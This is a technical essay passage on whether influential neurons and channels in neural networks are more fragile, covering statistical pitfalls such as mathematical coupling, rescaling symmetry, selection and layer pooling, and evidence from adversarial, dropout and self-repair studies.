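Suppose $\tau = 0.3$. Ten neurons from one network then give a standard error of 0.48. A thousand neurons from the same network reduce it to 0.30, and it stays at about 0.30 however many more we add. A hundred neurons from each of ten networks, also a thousand in total, give 0.10. The ten networks would have to differ in the ways we want to generalise over. Ten training runs of one design would show whether the pattern recurs with a new random initialisation, but not whether it holds in language models.

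### Dead salmon

Bocini is one of many researchers who report a correlation without an interval. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that weak statistics are a problem across the field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that appeared to predict the emotions shown. They had tested many spots without correcting for multiple comparisons.

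A network with random weights is AI's equivalent of a dead salmon, because it hasn't learned anything. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film reviews through a randomly initialised version of the language model BERT and found several patterns of activity that correlated significantly with whether a review was positive. A simple classifier trained on the activations also predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance.

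They propose using such networks as the standard of comparison. Researchers would run the same analysis on the trained network and on $B$ copies with random weights, then count how many copies, $k$, do at least as well. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the trained network has to beat every copy for its result to be significant. When Méloux and colleagues applied this test to film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. The test is not very sensitive with only 20 copies, though, and the trained network's advantage over them did grow in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies.

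Méloux and colleagues consider this a very low bar. They also want researchers to report uncertainty routinely, as in clinical trials, and to check whether the data could support several incompatible explanations equally well. But even the low bar would be a useful test of the supposed trade-off if somebody measured influence and fragility in copies of CLIP's image network with random weights. If the correlation were just as strong there, training couldn't be producing it, and the explanation would have to be the architecture or the way the two scores are calculated.

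## Can the way the two quantities are measured create the correlation?

Yes, the measurements can create an artificial correlation if the two scores share a component, if units work on different scales, if researchers pick units that score well, or if they mix units from different layers. Measuring more units doesn't fix this. Even if every channel in the layer had a score, the artificial correlation would remain, with a very narrow confidence interval.

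### A shared ingredient

A unit has activity $a$ on the clean input, activity $p$ on the disturbed input, and outgoing weight $w$. Switching the unit off removes $aw$ from the output, so its influence is $I = aw$. Its robustness is the share of its activity that remains under the disturbance, $R = p/a$. Bocini's scores are more elaborate but have roughly this form.

Suppose two units both have an outgoing weight of 1 and a disturbed activity of 2, but one has a clean activity of 8 and the other 4. The first has more influence (8 against 4) and less robustness (0.25 against 0.5). Higher clean activity raises the influence score and lowers the robustness score, which statisticians call mathematical coupling.

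To see how strong the effect is, we can take logarithms, which turn products into sums. Write $A$, $P$ and $W$ for the logarithms of $a$, $p$ and $w$, and suppose the three are independent across units, each with variance $s^2$. Then

$$\log I = A + W, \qquad \log R = P - A$$

The only term the two have in common is $A$, with opposite signs, so their covariance is $-s^2$. Each has variance $2s^2$. The correlation is therefore

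$$\frac{-s^2}{\sqrt{2s^2 \times 2s^2}} = -0.5$$

So three independent quantities produce a clear trade-off. It also appears in a rank correlation. If the logarithms are normally distributed, Spearman's rho is about −0.48. The correlation is stronger if clean activity varies more than the other two quantities. On the log scale, if its standard deviation is twice theirs, the correlation is −0.8.

Karl Pearson described this problem in 1897 and called it spurious correlation. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates it with measurements of three bones, grouped in threes at random. If all three bones are equally variable relative to their averages, dividing the first two measurements in each group by the third gives two ratios with a correlation of 0.5. The correlation is positive because the shared quantity divides both ratios. In our case, the shared quantity is clean activity,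 which multiplies one score and divides the other.

The coupling disappears if disturbed activity is proportional to clean activity, apart from noise unrelated to clean activity. For example, if every unit keeps about 40% of its activity, $R$ no longer depends on $a$. In intermediate cases, if $A$ and $P$ are equally variable and have correlation $q$, the correlation between influence and robustness is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1-q}$, which is −0.35 for $q = 0.5$ and −0.16 for $q = 0.9$. Mild disturbances, which leave units in much the same order, should therefore create a weaker correlation than severe ones.

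The sign also depends on the scoring formula. Because Bocini inverts ratios above 1, higher clean activity raises the robustness score of any unit that becomes more active under disturbance, which makes the coupling positive. In the sailboat examples activity fell each time, so the coupling was more likely negative for the ten channels. It could therefore have produced a correlation in the direction Bocini reports. The published scores show almost no correlation, but the confidence interval includes −0.5, so ten channels are too few to determine how much coupling there was.

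### Is a coupled correlation always false?

Stroke researchers have argued about this at length. Many studies had found that patients with worse impairment at the start recovered more, with correlations strong enough to suggest that doctors could predict recovery almost perfectly. Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery after stroke*, pointed out that recovery is the later score minus the first one, so the first score appears on both sides of the correlation. If the two scores are independent and equally variable, the first score and the recovery have a correlation of −0.71. (Log robustness is the same kind of difference, $P - A$. The −0.71 shrinks to −0.5 for influence because outgoing weights add variation of their own.)

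The correlation is also extreme whenever later scores vary much less than first scores. Hope and colleagues simulated patients who all improved by 33 points on a 66-point scale, with scores capped at 66. The correlation between first score and recovery was −0.90. When they shuffled the later scores among the patients, which destroyed any link between a patient's two scores, the correlation was still −0.88. A disturbance that pushes all units towards a similar level of activity would have the same effect on correlations with robustness.

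Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) replied in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* that coupling moves the correlation expected by chance away from zero, but doesn't make every such correlation an artefact. Coupling alone can't make patients' later scores less variable than their first scores. If the later scores are less variable, something else reduced the variability, whether proportional recovery or a ceiling on the scale, and the next step is to work out which.

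Both points carry over to neural networks. If a disturbance narrows the spread of activity across units, the most active units really have lost the largest share. But this wouldn't show that a unit's importance to later layers is related to its stability, because the effect depends on activity levels and not on outgoing weights.

### Removing the coupling

One remedy is to measure influence on half of the photographs and robustness on the other half. If we use the same clean photographs for both scores and they happen to suit a unit unusually well, its measured clean activity will be too high, and the unit will look both more influential and less robust than it is. With separate halves, this error affects only one score. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes the same error in trials of blood-pressure drugs. Many trials found larger falls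 in patients who started with higher readings, and researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients. The association disappeared under more suitable analyses.

Splitting the images only corrects for chance error, though. A unit that really is more active than others will be more active on both halves, so the −0.5 above remains. Bocini's scores contain little chance error, so splitting would probably change them only slightly.

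Matching on clean activity goes further by comparing units only with others of similar clean activity, or by adjusting for it statistically, so that the remaining differences in influence come from outgoing weights. In the model above, this brings the correlation to zero. But if strongly active units are easier to disturb, and are influential because they are strongly active, matching also removes this real trade-off. It seems best to report the correlation with and without matching.

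Goldsmith and colleagues also discuss the statistician Oldham's method, which compares the change with the average of the two measurements instead of with the first one. For units, this would mean measuring influence on both clean and disturbed images and averaging the logarithms. Clean and disturbed activity then count equally in the influence score, and the artificial correlation is zero if the two are equally variable. Goldsmith and colleagues prefer to look at the ratio of the two variances, alongside the correlation between the two measurements.

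### Units on different scales

Measuring fragility as the absolute change, $|p - a|$, as some rankings of neurons in language models do, avoids dividing by clean activity but can also create a correlation. Suppose each unit loses a fraction $f$ of its activity, and $f is unrelated to the unit's other properties. The unit's influence is $aw$ and its absolute change is $af$. Both contain $a$, and the same derivation as before gives a correlation of +0.5. Units with larger activity look more influential and more fragile, though no unit is more likely than another to lose a large fraction. The relative measure correctly gives a correlation of zero in this case.

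Absolute change has a deeper problem, because a unit's scale can be arbitrary, as it was for unit A in the two-unit network. The same freedom exists in the many networks that use ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. If we multiply its input by a positive number $c$, its output changes by the same factor. As *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) sets out, we can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias (a constant added to its input) by $c$, divide its outgoing weights by $c$, and get a network that computes exactly the same function. The rescaling affects some measures of influence and fragility but not others:

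| Measure | Effect of rescaling the unit by $c$ |
|---|---|
| Clean activity | × $c$ |
| Influence by zero ablation or doubling | none |
| Influence of adding a fixed amount to the activity | ÷ $c$ |
| Absolute change when the input is disturbed | × $c$ |
| Relative change when the input is disturbed | none |
| Relative change when fixed-size noise hits the incoming weights | ÷ $c$ |

We can choose a different $c$ for each unit, so we can put the units (except those that don't change at all) in any order of absolute fragility without altering their influence or the network's output. The same trained function could therefore show a perfect trade-off, no trade-off or the reverse.

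*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) tested how much the scale of units affects pruning. One existing method keeps the units whose activity varies most. Asiaee rescaled units by factors between 0.01 and 100, producing networks that computed identical functions, and ran the method on them. The overlap between the sets of units it kept (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.35, and random choice would give about a third. Multiplying each unit's variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights cancels the scale, and with that score the sets were identical.

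Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, cover rescaling symmetry in networks with pooling, skip connections and batch normalisation, which includes ResNets but not attention layers. They also show that the ordinary distance between two sets of weights can be arbitrarily large even when the two networks behave almost identically. Their alternative uses the product of the weights along each path through the network, which rescaling leaves unchanged. For example, a path with weights 2 and 3 has a product of 6, and so does the rescaled path with weights 20 and 0.3. When weights are perturbed, a large change in them may therefore not mean that a unit's role changed.

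Many language models don't use ReLU, but they can have the same problem. In the gated layers of the Llama models, each neuron's activity is the product of two parts, one of which is a plain weighted sum. We can multiply the weights of that part by $c$ and divide the neuron's outgoing weights by $c$, again without changing the function.

### Why training ties incoming weights to outgoing ones

In practice nobody rescales units at random, and training favours one particular scale. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that if training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, then for every neuron in a fully connected ReLU network

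$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\lVert w_{\text{in}} \rVert^2 - \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert^2\right) = 0$$

where $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ are the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, treated as vectors. The result follows from the rescaling symmetry. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the network's errors, so the gradient never pushes in the direction that would make one set of weights larger at the other's expense. The two squared lengths grow or shrink by the same amount. If both start small, their difference stays small, and a neuron that ends up with large incoming weights has large outgoing weights as well.

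Real training takes steps of finite size, so the balance is only approximate. Du and colleagues trained a three-layer network from a balanced start, and after 10,000 steps the squared lengths of the three layers' weights were 42.9, 43.8 and 43.7. From an unbalanced start, they were 55.5, 45.7 and 45.5. These figures are totals for whole layers. For convolutional networks, such as CLIP's image network, the theorem also covers only whole layers. Du and colleagues leave adaptive training methods, which are standard for large models, to future work. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also pushes towards balance, because for a given product of two lengths, the sum of their squares is smallest when the lengths are equal.

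Balance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights strengthens the artificial correlation. Suppose both sets of weights have length $s$. The neuron's clean activity is $sg$, where $g$ measures how well the ordinary input matches its incoming weights, and a disturbance changes its activity by $sh$, where $h$ measures how well the disturbance matches them. Its influence is then $s^2g$. If $s$, $g$ and $h$ are independent and equally variable on a log scale, then on that scale influence has a correlation of +0.63 with absolute change, compared with +0.41 if the incoming and outgoing lengths were unrelated. Its correlation with relative change, $h/g$, is −0.32. In this hypothetical network, influential neurons therefore look more fragile by the absolute measure and less fragile by the relative one, even though $h$ is independent of both $s$ and $g$.

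Scale-free measures remove the arbitrary part of this, but we have to choose them carefully. Asiaee's method of multiplying by outgoing weights works for choosing which units to keep, but it would fail as a measure of fragility because influence already contains those weights. In the earlier example with $a$, $w$ and $f$, it would raise the artificial correlation from 0.5 to 0.82. Relative change avoids that problem but again divides by clean activity. A third option is the correlation between a unit's clean and disturbed activity across many images. Rescaling doesn't change this measure, and it also detects a unit that keeps the same average activity while responding to different images. It still gives higher values to units whose normal activity varies a lot compared with the disturbance, so matching remains useful.

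### Choosing units that score well

Selection can create a negative correlation between two scores even when they are unrelated. If a university admits applicants on the sum of their marks in mathematics and music, the weaker mathematicians it admits will tend to be better musicians, because they needed higher music marks to get in.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for two independent scores $X$ and $Y$ that follow the standard normal distribution. Their sum and difference are independent of each other, so choosing units with a high sum narrows the spread of the sum and leaves the difference alone. Let $v$ be the fraction of the sum's variance that survives the selection. Among the chosen units,

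$$\text{corr}(X, Y) = \frac{v - 1}{v + 1}$$

Keeping the top tenth leaves $v = 0.169$, which gives a correlation of −0.71. This matches the figure from the stroke studies only by coincidence. Keeping the top half gives −0.47, and keeping the top hundredth gives −0.82. The effect is strongest when researchers study only a few outstanding units, as they often do in interpretability.

This is a general hazard, not a finding about the CLIP channels, which Bocini chose for selectivity rather than for a sum of influence and robustness. If selectivity depends on both, choosing channels by it might produce a weaker version of the same effect, but the published scores show almost no correlation to explain.

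A later study could run into the problem if it used Bocini's combined score to choose which neurons to examine. If selectivity barely varied, as it did among the ten channels, and the other three scores were independent and equally variable, influence and robustness would have a correlation of about −0.38 among the tenth of neurons with the highest combined scores.

Measuring every unit in the layer, or a random sample, avoids this problem. Where that is impractical, selecting units that meet a minimum on each score is safer than selecting units with a high total, because separate minimums don't create a correlation between independent scores.

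### Mixing layers

Layers can differ in both influence and fragility. A disturbance may grow as it passes through the network, which would make units in later layers less stable. Those units may also affect the output more directly. Pooling units from all layers would then produce a positive correlation between influence and fragility, even if no single layer had one.

Suppose we pool equal numbers of units from two layers, and the later layer's averages are higher on both scores by $D$ standard deviations (measured within a layer). If the correlation within each layer is $r$, the pooled correlation is

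$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{r + D^2/4}{1 + D^2/4}$$

With $D = 2$, pooling the layers turns a correlation of zero within each layer into +0.5. It turns a correlation of −0.3, meaning that influential units tend to be less fragile, into +0.35, so pooling can reverse the sign. If the later layer had more influence but less fragility, pooling would lower the correlation instead.

To keep differences between layers from affecting the correlation, we can calculate it within each layer and then average the results on Fisher's scale, giving larger layers more weight. We can do the same for different kinds of unit, such as neurons and attention heads, and for units from different models. Bocini's ten channels all come from one layer, so differences between layers can't have affected them.

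However, Bocini tested each channel on pictures of its own concept, and some concepts probably remain more recognizable than others after the disturbances. Shuffling pieces of a photograph breaks up a boat or a person, but flames, droplets and lines of writing may still look much the same. Three of the four most robust channels respond to Arabic writing, fire and droplets, while the two least robust respond to puppies and fashion models. Some of the variation in robustness may therefore come from the pictures rather than the channels. Comparing several channels that respond to the same concept, on the same pictures, would separate the two effects.

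## Are there reasons to expect a trade-off, or its opposite?

There are reasons to expect both a trade-off and its opposite, but they apply to different disturbances. An attacker gains most by moving the influential units, so those units should look fragile under attack. Training with noise, however, pushes a network to keep those units steady. Both arguments start from how a disturbance passes through a layer to the output.

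### How a disturbance reaches the output

If a small disturbance changes the activity of each unit $i$ in a layer by $\Delta a_i$, the output $y$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta y \approx \sum_i g_i \, \Delta a_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the unit's outgoing effect, the rate at which the output changes with the unit's activity through the later layers. In the last layer before the output, it is the outgoing weight. The formula is a first-order approximation that treats the later layers as linear, so it becomes unreliable for large changes.

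Switching a unit off changes its activity by $-a_i$, so by the same formula its influence is about $a_i g_i$. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this estimate instead of ablating millions of neurons one at a time.

Influence therefore depends on $g_i$, fragility is the size of $\Delta a_i$, and the formula doesn't link the two.

### An attacker's choice of units

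In the two-unit network from earlier, A copies the input $p$ and has an outgoing weight of 3, while B copies $q$ and has an outgoing weight of 1. Suppose an attacker can move the pair $(p, q)$ by a Euclidean distance of 1. Moving both inputs equally, by 0.71 each, changes the output by 2.83. The best attack moves $p$ by 0.95 and $q$ by 0.32, which changes the output by 3.16. This attack moves A three times as far as B, in proportion to their outgoing weights. Random noise of the same size would move A and B equally on average.

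For a larger network, let $v_i$ be the change in the input that raises unit $i$'s activity fastest (its gradient). The best attack adds up these directions, weighted by outgoing effect, and each unit then moves in proportion to

$$g_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} g_j \, (v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The left term is the trade-off, and the sum on the right is spillover from other units that respond to similar input patterns.

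*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) proves a closely related result. In a small linear network that compresses evidence about many classes into a narrow layer, the best attack changes each input in proportion to its effect on the margin between two classes. An ordinary gradient-based attack found nearly the same solution. The cosine similarity between the two attacks (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions it was zero.

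Spillover is the main weakness of the argument. If we add a unit C that copies $p$ but has no outgoing connections, the attack moves C as far as A, even though C has no influence. Such overlap is common because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share directions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) describes how an attacker can exploit this overlap. If 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with a target feature, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target by 1. In the paper's toy networks, which represented up to 100 features with 20 hidden units, vulnerability generally increased with superposition. A feature's fragility under attack may therefore depend as much on how many other features overlap with it as on its influence.

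The attack also depends on $g_i$, not $a_i g_i$. A unit with a normal activity of 12 and an outgoing weight of 1 has the same influence as A, but the attack moves it only a third as far. Many attacks on images limit the change to each pixel rather than the total change. In the two-unit network, such an attack would change $p$ and $q$ by the full allowance, so A and B would move equally. Under that limit, outgoing effects matter only where units call for opposite changes to the same pixel.

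Random input noise gives no such reason for a trade-off, because it moves a unit by an amount that depends only on $v_i$, though training may still link $v_i$ to $g_i$ by balancing incoming and outgoing weights. All units in a fully connected layer receive the same upstream activities $x$, so independent random noise of size $\sigma$ in every incoming weight typically changes each unit's summed input by $\sigma \lVert x \rVert$, regardless of the unit's influence. Relative to normal activity, strongly active units change least, which is again the coupling with clean activity.

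### Features that predict well and break easily

Another argument for a trade-off concerns what networks learn. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, its usefulness is its average agreement with the correct label:

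$$\rho = \mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,]$$

A useful feature is robust if this average, $\rho$, stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input, and non-robust otherwise. In their simplest model of training, the pressure to increase a feature's weight equals $\rho$ without an attack. Two features with $\rho = 0.6$ therefore get the same pressure, even if under attack one falls to 0.5 and the other reverses to −0.5.

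To show that real networks use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs slightly so that a trained network misclassified them, then relabelled them with the network's wrong answers. A picture that still looked like a cat might be labelled "dog". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new network got 63.3% right when the wrong labels were random. It got 43.7% right when each class always received the same wrong label, so that every robust feature was paired with the wrong label throughout training. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95.3%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4% respectively.

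So influential features can be fragile. But a trade-off requires the *most* influential features to be more fragile than the rest, and the argument doesn't imply that. Standard training doesn't optimise for robustness, so the ordering depends on the data. The toy networks in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) show the opposite ordering. They were trained to reproduce 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the strong ones 30 times larger. Networks trained on attacked inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak features. Because the networks minimised squared error, losing a weak feature added about 1/900 as much error as losing a strong one, so the features that mattered most were the robust ones. Elimadi built the data that way, though, so the result shows only that this ordering is possible.

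The relation may also depend on the training method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on versions of Tiny-ImageNet, another set of photographs, that contained mainly non-robust features. With labels, the networks reached 65% of the accuracy they had when trained on ordinary photographs. With contrastive learning, which uses no labels and learns to match differently altered copies of a picture, they reached only 7%. For robust features, the figures were 88% with labels and 78% with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues didn't test CLIP's training method, so it isn't clear which result is the better guide to Bocini's channels.

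Some attacks don't seem to use predictive features. Crawford and colleagues checked whether attacks on one network also changed the outputs of four others, trained identically from different starting points. When the attacker could change each pixel by only one brightness step out of 255, 51.4% of successful attacks had almost no effect on the other networks, compared with 0.1% when the attacker could use eight steps. This suggests that the attacks that had almost no effect on the others exploited a quirk of one network. So the units that look fragile under a very weak attack may differ from those that look fragile under a stronger one.

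*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that are entangled with the patterns behind robust features. One unit could therefore respond to both kinds of pattern, so units don't have to be either robust or non-robust.

### Noise costs more in an influential unit

The main argument for the opposite of a trade-off is that a network trained with noise has most to gain from steadying its influential units. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of activities, the correct answer is $t$, and each unit's activity includes independent noise $\varepsilon_i$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The expected squared error is

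$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i w_i (a_i + \varepsilon_i) - t\Big)^2\Big] = \Big(\sum_i w_i a_i - t\Big)^2 + \sum_i w_i^2 \sigma_i^2$$

The cross terms vanish because the noise has zero mean and is independent between units. This leaves the error without noise plus a penalty of $w_i^2 \sigma_i^2$ for each unit. With equal noise, the penalty for unit A is nine times the penalty for unit B.

A network can lower the penalty by relying less on noisy units or by making the units it relies on steadier. Both make influential units less fragile. For example, it could build a unit by averaging $k$ independent noisy copies, which divides the variance by $k$. If each copy uses the same amount of resources, the best number of copies is proportional to $|w_i|$, so A would get three times as many as B and have a third of B's variance.

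Dropout, a training method that switches units off at random, works differently. If each unit survives with probability $\theta$, and survivors are scaled up by $1/\theta$ to keep the average unchanged, the variance is $a_i^2(1-\theta)/\theta$ and the penalty becomes

$$\frac{1-\theta}{\theta} \sum_i (w_i a_i)^2$$

This is the sum of the squared zero-ablation influences, times a constant. Making a unit respond more reliably doesn't reduce the sum, because dropout silences reliable and unreliable units alike, but spreading influence across more units does. For example, one unit with an influence of 12 contributes 144, while four units that each have an influence of 3 contribute 36 in total. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) shows that in linear networks with one hidden layer, dropout tends to equalise the units' weights. Dropout may therefore narrow the differences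 in influence without making influential units any steadier.

It also puts little pressure on units that are rarely active. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) points out that dropping a feature has no effect when its value is already zero, so rare but informative features are penalized very little. The same might be true of a channel that responds only to Arabic writing, though it would have a high influence score on pictures of Arabic writing. The simple squared penalty also doesn't hold for every kind of network. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) shows that for linear classifiers, the penalty can stay bounded as a weight grows without limit. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) reports that in deep networks, the penalty can even be negative.

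The argument also depends on the assumption that noise is independent across units. If two units have outgoing weights of 3 and −3 and share the same noise, their errors cancel. Both units are influential and could be very unstable, yet training would put no pressure on either to become more stable.

Perhaps the biggest limitation is that training protects only against the disturbances it includes. Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its inputs, should steady influential units against those alterations, but not necessarily against others. Crawford and colleagues examined a similar question with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its error low when its weights change slightly. This made attacks that exploit one network's quirks less common. But the average change to an image needed to manipulate predictive features was 0.38, the same as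 after ordinary training, compared with 1.61 after training on attacked images.

### Stiff and sloppy directions

Retraining requires a different argument because it can change every weight at once. Near a trained solution, moving the weights a distance $d$ in some direction raises the training error by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda d^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature in that direction. Directions with high curvature are called "stiff", and those with very low curvature are called "sloppy". The terms come from systems biology. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that researchers in that field could vary the rate constants in their models by orders of magnitude with little effect on the fit to data.

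The data determine stiff directions, those with high curvature, most precisely. In standard statistical models, the variance of an estimate from $n$ examples is at least about $1/(n\lambda)$ along a direction with curvature $\lambda$. If one direction has 10,000 times the curvature of another, the lower limit on its typical error is 100 times smaller. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) found only a handful of stiff directions in a deep network trained to classify, as many as there were classes. If influential units correspond to these directions, those units should vary least from one training run to the next.

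The brain may have a parallel. *Cortical state transitions and stimulus response evolve along stiff and sloppy parameter* describes evidence that a subset of highly active, stable neurons steadies a whole circuit's activity while other neurons fluctuate, but notes that other research challenges this.

However, a stiff direction usually combines many weights and needn't correspond to a unit. Suppose two units always have identical activity, and the network fits the data only if their outgoing weights add up to 4. The sum is then stiff, but the difference can take any value. One training run could produce weights of 4 and 0, and another 1 and 3. The data determine the pair's joint influence, but not how the two units share it. Training runs can also differ by a swap of any two hidden units, along with their weights, which doesn't change what the network computes.

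Curvature alone also doesn't determine how much weights move during training. *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) found that under stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on small random batches, weights fluctuated more in directions of high curvature. Other analyses, reviewed in *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), predict roughly equal fluctuations in all directions. These results concern fluctuations within a single run, so they don't refute the prediction about separate runs, but they make it less safe to assume that weights are stable in high-curvature directions.

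### Redundancy and self-repair

Self-repair, such as by the backup units described earlier, can also hide a unit's influence. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed an attention layer from a 7-billion-parameter language model and found that a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. The model had been trained without dropout, so it hadn't learned to compensate from having units removed during training.

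Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads. They compared what a head adds directly to the correct answer's score with how far the score falls when the head is replaced. If a head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and it can be very large. In an example from *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing three heads that supply the correct name reduced that name's lead over a competing name by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated.

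Later units do this repair, so it lowers a unit's measured influence without changing how that unit responds to a disturbance. Suppose four units have direct effects of 5, 3, 2 and 1, and their fragility follows the same order, which is a perfect trade-off. If later units repair 90% of the largest effect, the measured influences are 0.5, 3, 2 and 1, and the rank correlation between influence and fragility falls from +1 to −0.2. Repair could also hide the opposite pattern, in which influential units tend to be less fragile.

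How much self-repair matters for small disturbances depends on its mechanism. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one. In their account, some later units oppose the earlier unit all the time, and ablation removes what they were opposing. They tested this in four language models that were judging whether statements were true, varying the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most in steps instead of only deleting it. The contributions of 68 out of 81 later units changed roughly in proportion to the signal, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure wouldn't have changed at first. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsehood, so they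 weren't a random sample.

If constant opposition is the usual mechanism, $g_i$ already includes it, because it counts every path through the later layers. The opposition would then affect the response to both ablation and small disturbances. If the usual mechanism is instead backups that activate only after a failure, ablation would understate how strongly the output responds to small changes in the unit.

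### Predictions for each disturbance

The table compares the expected fragility of influential units with that of other units. For noise and attacks, fragility is measured by absolute change.

| Argument | Random input noise | Adversarial input | Weight noise | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers favour units with large outgoing effects | No relation | More fragile, unless spillover or per-pixel limits dominate | No relation | No prediction |
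| Training uses brittle features that predict well | No prediction | Some are fragile, but not necessarily more than other units | No prediction | No prediction |
| Noise costs more in influential units | Steadier if training included similar noise | Steadier if training included similar attacks | Steadier if training included weight noise | No prediction |
| Data determine stiff directions best | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Steadier as groups, but not necessarily as single units |
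| Other units make up for losses | Can hide or reverse a relation | Can hide or reverse a relation | Can hide or reverse a relation | Can hide or reverse a relation; roles may also move between units |

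## Do influential units change more when the input is disturbed?

In two image classifiers, the neurons that change most under attack tend to contribute more to the wrong answer, but part of that correlation comes from how the study measured contribution. In language models, the few neurons that change most under heavy noise include some that are essential to the model. We can infer little from this about the other neurons, and the figures for those are mixed.

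### Neurons that an attack moves

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tested a claim close to the argument that attacks tend to target units with large outgoing effects. They ranked all the neurons in the last layer before the output in two image networks, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on 200 classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. This layer has 512 neurons in the standard version of both networks.

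For each class, they took pictures of other things and altered the pixels slightly until the network gave that class as its answer. A neuron's fragility score is its average absolute change between the clean and the altered pictures. Its importance score is its contribution to the attacked class,

$$\varphi = p\,w$$

where $p$ is the neuron's activity on the altered picture and $w$ is its outgoing weight to the attacked class. After this layer the network only takes a weighted sum, so $\varphi$ is exactly how far the attacked class's score would fall if we switched the neuron off.

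On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across the ten classes and averaged 0.43. On ImageNet, it was above 0.35 for more than 85% of the classes and above 0.40 for more than half. With 512 neurons, the confidence interval around 0.43 runs from about 0.35 to 0.50, so the sample is not too small.

The problem is that the importance score uses the altered pictures. If $a$ is the neuron's activity on the clean picture, we can split its contribution into two parts:

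$$p\,w = a\,w + (p - a)\,w$$

The first part is the neuron's contribution on the clean picture. The second is the neuron's change under attack, multiplied by its weight. The fragility score is the size of the neuron's change, so the test correlates each neuron's change with a sum that contains that change.

Suppose two neurons both have a weight of 2 to the attacked class. The attack raises the first neuron's activity from 0 to 5, while the second neuron's activity stays at 3. On the altered picture, the first contributes 10 and the second 6, so the neuron that changed more looks more important. On the clean picture, the first contributes 0 and the second 6, so the second looks more important. The clean contribution is the relevant one because it reflects what the network normally relies on.

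The result is only partly circular, though, because a change raises a neuron's contribution only if it has the same sign as $w$, and an attacker is expected to cause changes of that sign. The ranking also uses signed contributions, so a neuron that strongly opposes the attacked class comes last, however influential it is. If an attack silences such a neuron, its activity changes a lot but its rank is low, which lowers the correlation. So 0.43 could be too high or too low as an estimate of how influence relates to fragility under attack. Correlating the change with the size of $a\,w$ would be a better test, and would need only the same recorded activities and weights.

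Zhang and colleagues also compared the top 20 neurons on each list, using a similarity score based on how many insertions, deletions and replacements it takes to turn one list into the other. The CIFAR-10 average was 0.554. But under the paper's formula, two lists of 20 with no neurons in common score 0.5, because 20 replacements turn one into the other and the combined length is 40. Lists of equal length can't score lower than that, yet the lowest reported score is 0.46. The calculation must have differed from the printed formula, so we can't tell from these scores how much the lists overlapped.

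In another experiment, they measured influence using only clean pictures. They took the 10% of neurons in VGG-16 that changed most under attack, multiplied their activity by a factor below 1, and tested the network's accuracy. Accuracy collapsed when the factor reached about 0.7. Applying the same factor to an equal number of other neurons, chosen at random, had little effect. So the fragile neurons, as a group, were also influential on clean pictures. Part of this could still come from scale, which affects both scores.

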